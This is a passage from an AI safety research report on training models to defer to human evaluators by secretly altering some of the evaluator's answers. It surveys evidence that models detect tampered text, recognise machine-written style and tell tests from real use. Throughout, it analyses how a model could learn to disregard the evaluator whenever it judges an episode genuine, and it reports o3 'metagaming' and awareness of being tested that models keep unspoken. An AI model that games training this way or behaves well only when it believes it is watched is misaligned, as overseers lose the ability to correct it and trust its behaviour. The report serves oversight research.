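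In some trials, Lindsey also changed the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He added a pattern associated with bread while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply. The model then became more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model evidently checked the word against some record of what it had been about to say. For an evaluator's answer, the corresponding record would be the proxy, so such a check would be harmless. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable.

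Most models in these studies are open, partly because developers of leading closed models often don't let outsiders prefill their reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on stronger models. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions where it gave the same preference across seven phrasings. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and checked whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it reported the insertion when asked.

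Claude Opus 4.5 reported between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm on its own text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open models reported almost none. This contrast supports Napa and colleagues' suspicion that frontier models would be the best at detecting changes to reasoning. Results from open models alone probably understate the risk of detection.

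How often models report edits also depends on how researchers ask. Opus 4.5 reported about 35% of insertions into its reasoning when it had to answer at once, but 95% under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried. It reported them much more often when it was allowed to reason or was told in detail how the text was inserted. Models rarely reported edits without being asked. When the researchers asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the changes.

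Reporting an insertion and resisting it often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was inserted | Returned to its preference without reporting | Reported without returning to its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn of the conversation | 28% | 4% |

A model may quietly return to its own preference because that preference is strong enough to prevail whoever wrote the text. This is a simpler explanation than that the model has detected the tampering and is hiding the fact. Wang and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by having other models rewrite the inserted text in a different style while keeping its position. The rewriting made the odds that Opus 4.5 would report the insertion 4.7 times as high, but hardly changed how often it returned to its preference. When the text opposed that preference, the odds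 of returning were 32 times as high in one analysis, while the odds of a report less than doubled.

This result is the most informative of the group for the perturbation scheme. Opus 4.5's reports show that it could use style as a sign of tampering, but the sign had almost no influence on whether it followed the text. The conditional policy would require that influence. However, Opus 4.5 had not been rewarded for acting on the sign, and the perturbation scheme would reward a model for doing so.

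Wang and colleagues also found an unintended clue. The software they used to replay longer transcripts had added hidden formatting tags to some messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when explaining its verdicts, and removing them changed its verdicts substantially. A program that trainers use to insert altered answers could leave a similar mark, so genuine answers should pass through the same program.

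### When a correct "yes" means little

Even a model that correctly reports tampering may not have detected it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added patterns to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked it whether it had detected an injected thought, yes or no. They measured how far the injection moved the model's answer from "no" towards "yes". With the strongest injection at the first layer, the answer moved towards "yes" in 97.3% of trials, so the model appeared to detect the injection almost every time.

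The researchers then repeated the injections but asked questions whose answer was plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They found that the injection had made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. The model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured on the logarithmic scale it uses to score possible tokens, rose by 3.19 for the question about the injection and by 3.22 for the unrelated ones.

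Interfering with the activations caused this bias. Without an injection, the model leaned strongly towards "no". The result shows why researchers should ask the model an unrelated question as a control, but it doesn't show that edits to text produce the same bias. Napa and colleagues left half of the texts unaltered to guard against a model that always says yes.

Hahami and colleagues got much better evidence when they asked the same small model a different question. They injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked which one it was. A general tendency to say yes can't help the model answer this. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection was in the early layers.

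A model can also correctly report an injection for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) studied two models that appeared to detect injected patterns, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and found that both also reported an injection when the experimenters left the activations alone and made the input odd instead. The models may have detected only that something was irregular. Detecting irregularity would be enough for a conditional policy if altered answers were irregular more often than genuine disagreements.

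A "no" is just as hard to interpret, because some denials reflect a tendency to answer "no" even when the model has the information needed to answer correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how injected patterns lead to a report, and describes components late in the network that promote "no" as the default answer. Signs of an injection suppress these components. Removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests substantially improved detection.

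### Acting on a sign without reporting it

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour and its reports can depend on different signals. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Five models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

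One study found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracked how unexpected the latest token was. Strengthening the pattern made the model's next prediction less certain. This signal of unexpected text therefore affects what the model does, whether or not anyone asks about it.

G. and Lindsey then had the model answer a question and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. If the prompt was to think of a food and the prefill began with haggis, the model usually reported a prefill. Its verdict depended on comparing the answer's topic with an intention it had stored while reading the prompt. When they overwrote this intention with one taken from a prompt about haggis, the model stopped reporting the prefill. Applying only the part of this change that involved the patterns for surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, and applying only the rest reproduced the full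 effect.

So the signal that made Llama's predictions less certain played no part in its report. The experiment used simple prompts and a model well behind the frontier, and a change in certainty matters much less than a decision to disregard an evaluator. But nothing in the perturbation scheme would teach a model to report the signal it acts on, because training rewards it for acting on the supplied answer and never for describing why. The model might learn to follow perturbed answers by detecting a subtle difference in them, without ever being able to tell its developers that it does.

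Asking a model whether it noticed an alteration is therefore a weak test for a conditional policy. The model may say "yes" because of a bias or because something seems generally odd, and it may say "no" by default. Opus 4.5's reports also varied with a sign that did not affect its actions. Trainers can learn more by taking evaluator answers that differ from the proxy, presenting each one with and without the suspected tell while keeping everything else the same, and watching what the model does. If the model followed 96% of the answers with the tell and 60% of those without it, the tell would account for a difference of 36 percentage points, whatever the model reported.

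That test covers only the signs of alteration that trainers think of. Trainers could search the model's activations for others, but finding information there doesn't prove that the model uses it. For example, G. and Lindsey could easily read Llama's entropy from its activations, yet pushing the activations along the patterns they found for it barely changed the output. Trainers would likewise have to change any suspicious pattern and see whether the model still follows the evaluator.

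## Traces left by machine-written answers

Claude Opus 4.5 reported inserted text much more often when another model had rewritten it in a different style. Trainers would give a model a similar clue if people wrote the genuine answers and a language model wrote the altered ones. The chef's slips might read "2 spoons, ham's salty", while the owner's, written by a chatbot, might read "Add three spoons of salt to achieve a well-balanced flavour". Both amounts are plausible, but the trainee can tell the slips apart by their style alone.

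### What detectors measure

Researchers have built many classifiers that try to recognise machine-written text. In 2019, OpenAI published output from its GPT-2 models partly to help people train such classifiers (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

The simplest clue is word choice. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) trained basic classifiers on little more than weighted word counts, and the classifiers separated human from machine text better as the texts grew longer. Some detectors also check how much sentence length varies, because it tends to vary more in human writing than in machine writing.

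Unusually probable wording is another clue. A model mostly generates words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text has low surprisal when the same model scores it. Detectors often use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal in nats. An average of 0.69 nats gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. DetectGPT makes slightly reworded copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies, as machine text tends to be.

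Different models assign different probabilities to the same wording, so a text's wording can reveal which model family wrote it. *LLMDet* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) estimated each text's perplexity under eight older models and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier recognised 99.0% of human texts, and 98.5% of the texts it labelled human were human. However, the human texts came from a different collection than the prompts for the machine texts, so differences in subject and format may have helped. The method also did worse on some short texts until the researchers added a correction for length.

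Some families have favourite phrases too. In an experiment on identifying authors, GPT-5 remarked that Claude often writes "not merely X but Y".

### Models that recognise their own writing

A language model can also act as a detector. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by showing each model two summaries of the same news article and asking which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models most easily distinguished their own summaries from those written by humans. They did worse when shown only one summary at a time, and GPT-4 rarely identified any text as its own, even when it was.

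Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The skill also carried over from one collection of news articles to another.

Other studies from that period had conflicting results. Lindsey cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a more positive result from Ackerman and colleagues, who found that the chat version of a small Llama 3 model recognised its own text across various tasks. They also found a pattern in its activations that they could change to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

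In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged all the texts. When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author because it thought GPT-5 had not been released.

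The models also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had written each text. Their average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, while always answering no would have scored 90%. Their answers could still contain some information despite the low accuracy. For example, a model that said yes to half of its own texts and a quarter of the others would score 72.5%, even though it was twice as likely to say yes to its own.

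Detecting perturbed answers requires less of a model than these tests do. The model only has to sort answers into two groups, without naming the author or knowing anything about other models, and it can practise over thousands of episodes. The fine-tuning by Panickssery and colleagues is closer to this than questioning a model that hasn't been trained for the task, though it used explicit labels that the perturbation scheme wouldn't provide.

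They also found that models preferred their own summaries, and that this preference was stronger in models with stronger self-recognition after fine-tuning. If trainers used a copy of the model to write the altered answers, the model might follow those answers partly because it preferred the writing. It would earn the reward without becoming any more deferential to a human evaluator.

### Error rates and rewording

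A detector usually gives each text a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

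*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that a detector of machine-written Russian text, using only 22 features, reached an AUROC of 0.997 on output from OpenAI models left out of its training. It caught 95% of these texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. When the researchers left out a genre instead, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human texts in the news and science tests, but 31% in the search-engine marketing test. A detector can therefore work very well on familiar kinds of writing and badly on others.

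Rewording can also defeat a detector. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to paraphrase news text written by GPT-2, which lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. A detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output was less affected. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught all of the original machine texts and about 92% of the paraphrases.

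The researchers then tried up to five rounds of rewording on text from Llama-2-13B:

| Detector | Caught before rewording | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the probability of the wording | 99% | 65% | 48% |
| OpenAI's larger trained detector | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Threshold on entropy | 0% | 10% | 12% |

Each figure again allows 1% of human texts to be wrongly flagged. The last row shows that rewording can add a trace as well as remove one.

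These results apply more to existing detectors than to a model in the perturbation scheme. OpenAI trained its detector before anyone reworded the texts, whereas the model would see reworded answers throughout training and could learn patterns in the paraphraser's wording. A newer detector may also detect paraphrased text that an older one misses. *NormDetect* (2026) gives the example of a paraphrased abstract that scored just below one detector's threshold and well above NormDetect's own, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

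Rewording may also change what an answer says. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases from one of the programs kept all or most of the original content, but even a small change could turn an evaluator's answer into a different one. If trainers reword only the altered answers, they also leave a difference between these and the genuine ones. Rewriting every answer in one style would reduce that difference.

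### A limit for any detector

However good a detector is, it can't separate two sources that write identically. Sadasivan and colleagues express this limit in terms of total variation distance, or TV:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

As with *d* and *f* earlier, the share of machine texts caught can be at most TV higher than the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The highest possible ROC curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

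If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, so even the best detector would rank a random pair correctly less than 60% of the time. The limit rises to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875, if TV is 0.5.

The Russian detector caught 95% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, so the distance between the two sources in that test was at least about 0.94, where 1 means complete separation.

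Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as language models get better at imitating people. In their estimates, larger GPT-2 models were closer to human web text than smaller ones. These estimates relied on a greatly simplified version of the text, in which they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Developers train current chatbots to be helpful, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing. The Russian results suggest that the gap had not closed by 2026, at least for the texts in that test.

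### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector often has more than one text to examine. Someone who suspects that a social media account is automated can read hundreds of its posts. If all of them come from the same source, small differences accumulate. As the number of independent texts grows, the distance between a human-written collection and a machine-written one approaches 1, unless the two sources write identically.

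In one experiment, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If 0.73 had been the best possible result for one text, two independent texts could have raised it only to about 0.85. So either the single-text detector missed some evidence, or the pairs were not fully independent.

They also give a formula for the number of texts. If *δ* is the total variation distance for one text and *ε* is the desired AUROC, their theorem says that a detector requires a number of texts on the order of

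(1/*δ*²) × log(1/(1 − *ε*))

The proof is meant to show that (1/*δ*²) × ln(2/(1 − *ε*)) texts are enough, not that this many are necessary. For a distance of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, that is 100 × ln 20, or about 300 texts. The proof also relies on the assumption that the best detector always reaches the limit in Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, which is not true in general. Without that assumption, the same method needs 461 texts to guarantee an AUROC of 0.9.

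Far fewer may be enough in practice. Suppose the altered and genuine answers differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase. In both cases below, the distance for one answer is 0.1.

| Phrase | In altered answers | In genuine answers | Best AUROC with one answer | Answers needed for an AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in both | 55% | 45% | 0.55 | About 81 |
| Only in altered answers | 10% | 0% | 0.55 | 16 |

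The second phrase needs fewer answers because a single occurrence identifies the source. Squared Hellinger distance reflects this difference, while total variation distance does not. It is calculated by taking the difference between the square roots of the two sources' probabilities for each outcome, squaring it, and adding up the results. The total is about 0.01 for the first phrase and 0.10 for the second.

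*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the standard result that the required number of samples is 1 divided by this squared distance, up to a constant factor. The 1/*δ*² in Chakraborty and colleagues' formula therefore describes the hardest cases, while for a mark that appears only in altered answers, the number grows roughly as 1/*δ*. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the theory to cases where one source is much rarer than the other, as altered answers would be.

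### Several altered answers in one episode

A model may query the evaluator several times in one episode. If trainers alter either all of the answers in an episode or none of them, the model can combine evidence from several answers. Suppose the chatbot writes "well-balanced" on 10% of the owner's slips and the chef never uses the word. The trainee has a 10% chance of seeing the word on one forged slip, but a 41% chance of seeing it at least once in a set of five. If she sees it on any slip, she can treat all of that morning's slips as forged.

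Answers in the same episode often concern the same subject, so five of them may provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula requires more texts when the texts depend on one another.

Trainers could alter only one answer per episode, but the altered answer may then contradict the genuine answers around it. Altering related answers together avoids the contradiction but gives the model more machine-written text to examine. The better choice depends on whether the model notices machine-written style or contradictions more easily.

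The model can't combine evidence across episodes in the same way. Trainers decide at random each time whether to alter the answer, so an altered answer in one episode doesn't make the answer in the next any more suspicious. The distance for a single episode still limits how well the model can tell whether trainers altered that episode's answer.

### A detector that nobody designed

Over many episodes, however, the model can learn what the difference looks like. Trainers never tell it which answers they altered, and they reward it for following every answer, but it can still learn to tell altered answers from the rest by learning when guessing fails.

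In the earlier example, trainers alter a tenth of the answers, and the proxy agrees with 98% of the genuine ones. A model that always guesses fails on 11.8% of queries, and about 85% of those failures involve an altered answer. Any trace of machine writing therefore helps to predict when the proxy will lose the reward. A model that acts on its guess loses the reward almost every time the trace is present, but rarely when it is absent. Training can therefore strengthen the model's response to the trace even if nobody has noticed it.

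Over 10,000 episodes, the model would encounter about 1,000 altered answers. That seems a reasonable number to learn from, since two older models learned to recognise their own writing from summaries of 500 articles. The comparison is loose because a reward for the whole action is a noisier signal than a label for each text. The model might also learn to follow every answer before it learns to use the trace.

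### Style is independent of surprise

A trainee who flags every surprising slip still follows the chef's corrections, but relying on style doesn't ensure this. The chef writes "ham's salty" the same way whether or not he agrees with her guess, and the chatbot writes in its own way whatever amount the owner has chosen. She can therefore recognise the forgeries by style and still ignore the chef when he corrects her.

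Suppose a model recognised altered answers as well as the Russian detector recognised machine text, with *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01. With the earlier figures, the conditional policy would lose only about 0.023 in training. If the evaluator later disagreed with the proxy on 30% of queries, the model would disregard the evaluator on 29.7% of all queries, almost as many as if it always guessed.

These error rates come from documents, and short answers would probably be harder to classify. But a realistic alteration isn't enough, because a trainer could choose a plausible amount of salt and still reveal the forgery through the style of the sentence around it. A model can also use style to detect altered judgements about which plan is better, where it has no sum to recompute and no fact to look up.

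False alarms can seriously harm a student whose essay is mistaken for machine writing, but here they only lead the model to follow a genuine answer that it takes for an altered one. If the model's detector became less reliable on new subjects and flagged more human writing, the model would defer more often. The same might happen if evaluators began to draft their answers with a chatbot. Trainers can't count on this effect, because the detector could also start flagging less.

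A short answer such as "plan B" has almost no style to recognise, and a program can alter it by changing one letter. If the evaluator adds a paragraph of reasons, people have more to inspect, but trainers then have to write a matching paragraph for every altered answer.

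## Episodes that look like tests

Even if synthetic answers perfectly match the style and wording of the evaluator's real ones, a model can still detect the perturbations if developers make them only in episodes that look like tests. It could then follow the evaluator's stated answer in those episodes and rely on its own prediction of the answer in episodes that look like real use.

The best evidence on contextual clues like this one comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or doing real work. Developers study it because a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only then. Perturbed episodes tend to look like tests too, because trainers have to run them where a bad action does no harm.

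Altered episodes have to resemble both the other training episodes and real use. Running every training episode in the same artificial setting would hide the alterations, but a model that followed the evaluator's answers only in that setting would get the same reward in training as one that always followed them.

### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026). The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

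Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance with another. They kept four of the five, added 16 new ones, and used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best combination of up to five questions for each model. They scored each transcript by the share of these questions to which the model answered "test". Their collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use.

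Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). By the formula in the previous section, an AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the test transcripts and the real ones. Part of that distance comes from subject matter, because many of the tests were short questions and many of the real transcripts were coding sessions. The distance would be smaller if trainers used the same kinds of task for altered and genuine answers.

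One of the 20 questions is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in a concrete, real-world way. If trainers keep altered episodes harmless, the answer for those episodes will be "no". Another is whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally, with informal phrasing and reactive follow-ups. That question was in the best combination for four of six models.

A model's verdict also depends on what it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 where transcripts from two sets of practical tasks came from, it nearly always answered that they came from a test. But it almost never answered that someone was measuring a model when they asked about the motive behind the same transcripts.

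The writing around an answer can also suggest that an episode is a test. Six models judged real transcripts produced by each of the six, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The effect remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. So trainers who build altered episodes from an older model's conversations should build the unaltered ones from the same conversations.

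### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

An episode can look artificial because of the task or because of details such as fake tool results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the software tools while another model does the task. They added a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

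They then took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised each task, and re-ran the tasks in the simulation. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%. But when the simulated tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models did better than chance, often citing the high stakes in their reasoning.

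This is encouraging for the perturbation scheme, because trainers can alter an answer about an ordinary task without inventing a dramatic one. However, an evaluator matters most when the stakes are high, and high-stakes tasks look most like tests. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion of a task would do little harm if the same tasks were equally common in tests and in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious in both. Trainers can match how often these tasks appear only if the model already does enough high-stakes work in real use for them to copy.

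Newer models are harder to fool with simulated transcripts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the model under test to make the simulation more realistic. The simulator wrote four drafts of each simulated message or tool result. The copy criticised each draft, the simulator revised it, and after two rounds the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The table shows how often the tested model judged the simulated transcript more realistic than a real one, which would be 50% of the time for a perfect simulation.

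| Model | Ordinary simulation | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In a related experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred the ordinary simulation 66% of the time, so the same kind of episode can fool one model and not another.

Much of the difference between the transcripts in the table comes from the tasks. To remove that difference, the researchers restarted 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message and compared each simulation with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither the revision method nor running the model inside real coding software brought the score up to 20%. These scores are much worse than Souly and colleagues' near-chance result, probably partly because the models are newer, although the simulations and sessions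 also differed.

Making an episode more realistic can also defeat its purpose. The simulations drifted from the situations the researchers had asked for as Ahlqvist and colleagues revised them, most of all with GPT-5.5. If trainers let a similar process revise an altered answer, the most realistic version might be one that agrees with the proxy, and training on it would teach the model nothing about deference.

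### Replaying real conversations

Developers can start from a real episode instead of inventing a realistic one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply, which was not sent to any user.

GPT-5.2 then classified transcripts of its own replies as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each kind of traditional test as a test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with homework. The rate for replayed conversations was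 within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so at most about 14%.

The loss formula from earlier shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose trainers perturb a tenth of the answers, the proxy agrees with 98% of genuine ones, and the genuine answers come from real conversations. If the altered answers appear in traditional tests, a model with GPT-5.2's detection rates has a *d* of about 0.99 and an *f* of about 0.05. The conditional policy then loses only 0.018 in training, and if the evaluator later disagrees with the proxy on 30% of queries, it disregards the evaluator on about 28% of all queries. If the altered answers appear in replayed conversations instead, *d* is at most 0.14 and the policy loses at least 0.10. A model that always guesses loses 0.118, so recognising tests would barely increase reward.

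Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, websites and other software that have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A second model then had to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It mistakenly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

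Despite these results, a model might still notice the difference if detecting it earned a reward. The researchers improved the second model's instructions along with the simulation, but they didn't train that model on thousands of examples. A replay can also change a model's behaviour without looking like a test. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replays predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system.

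For the perturbation scheme, trainers could cut off a conversation where the model queries the evaluator, insert an altered answer, and score the model's next action. They wouldn't need to simulate anything after that action, because later events can't affect a decision the model has already made. This works best when a single action shows whether the model followed the answer.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

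In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during a training run aimed at capabilities. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the figure measures how often the model, without prompting, wrote in its reasoning that an alignment test was an alignment test. The run was part of the original training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

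The rise therefore shows that o3 wrote about alignment tests more often, but it doesn't show how many it could have recognised if asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and answers to direct questions as closer to an upper bound. For the perturbation scheme, even the upper bound may be too low, because training could make a model better at recognising altered episodes than its answers to direct questions suggest.

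The figure also doesn't show what o3 did with the recognition. Over the same training, o3 did more of what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, a wider category that covers reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In one scenario, metagaming increased while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. But the earlier research found that remarks about being in a test did affect how often the released o3 misbehaved.

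Incentives seem to affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In another scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a test would stop its developers from deploying it. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would stop deployment, they saw no such increase. The perturbation scheme also gives the model an incentive to recognise altered episodes if they look different.

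Later training doesn't necessarily remove such reasoning. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples between the end of this training and o3's release. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing its reasoning down.

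Developers' reports on their 2026 models have the same difficulty. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did but could often tell them from real use without saying so. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) likewise describes significant awareness of being tested that the model doesn't always put into words. Claude Sonnet 5, released later that month, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, according to Anthropic's report on it (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives its findings on evaluation awareness as one reason for caution about a lack of observed failures.

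Researchers can study the effect of test recognition by suppressing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic weakened the model's internal patterns associated with tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. If the notes are accurate, the effect of recognition varies by behaviour, so an experiment on harmful requests wouldn't show how recognition affects deference to an evaluator.

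### Altering answers in live use

However realistic the episodes are, trainers can copy only what exists when they train. They can't reproduce next year's events, or the full consequences of powers that nobody has yet given the model. A model could follow the evaluator throughout training and start guessing once it encounters something that training could not have contained. The model wouldn't have to plan this, because a habit learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

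One reply is to keep perturbing answers after release. For each live query, a random draw decides whether to alter the answer, and the system rewards the model for following the answer either way. Because the draw doesn't depend on the surroundings, nothing in them, such as a new event or a new power, can reveal whether the answer was altered. The scheme would have to continue for as long as deference mattered, since the world keeps changing.

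Even with random draws, the model could use its own confidence to help tell altered answers from genuine disagreements, like the trainee in the earlier example who was sure of most of her pots.

The drawback is that real users would sometimes receive an action based on a false answer. In the restaurant, guests would get the soup with three spoons of salt. A service that handled a million queries a day and altered a tenth of them would act on up to 100,000 false answers daily. Companies already experiment on users through A/B tests, in which different people receive different versions of a product, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts that large deployments use them. But a company running an A/B test can offer two versions it believes are acceptable, whereas a trainer who alters an answer knows the altered version isn't what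 the evaluator said.

Trainers could alter far fewer answers, such as one in a thousand. The service would then produce about 1,000 altered episodes a day, which trainers could combine with 9,000 randomly chosen unaltered ones to restore the 10% share in training. This would cut the number of affected users by 99%, but it wouldn't help anyone whose affected query had serious consequences. Restricting alterations to unimportant queries would protect these users, but it would teach the model that it can safely ignore the evaluator on important ones.

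A safer version would split the episode in two. One copy of the model receives the genuine answer and serves the user, while another receives an altered answer in the same live context, and trainers score its action and discard it. The second copy can't tell from anything it has seen that its action won't take effect. This works for a single reply or decision, but long tasks are harder because each action changes what the model sees next. Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for safety tests of agents, where reconstructing the outside world exactly may be infeasible and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to predict.

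## Making altered answers match genuine ones

Random draws in live use stop a model from recognising altered answers by their surroundings, but it could still recognise them by their content, so trainers also need altered answers that look like genuine disagreements. Three of the designs below (evaluator swapping, common rewriting and surprise matching) were devised for this report, though other people may have proposed them too. Adversarial filtering comes from research on benchmarks and is adapted here for an evaluator's answers.

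We can compare them using one query. A town can afford to open its library on Sundays or send a book van round the villages, but not both. An AI system that plans the budget asks the head librarian which she prefers. Based on her past answers, the system's proxy assigns a 90% probability to Sunday opening and 10% to the van. She replies, "Sundays. Working people can't get here in the week." The trainers want the system to receive an answer favouring the van.

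If a chatbot writes the altered answer, it may produce "The van would be the more impactful choice, as it ensures equitable access", which doesn't sound like the evaluator.

### Evaluator swapping

Trainers can put the same query to the deputy librarian, who favours the van and writes, "Van. The villages have had nothing since the bus stopped." They give the model this answer in place of the head librarian's. The answer shows no signs of machine generation, and its reason supports its choice because one person wrote both.

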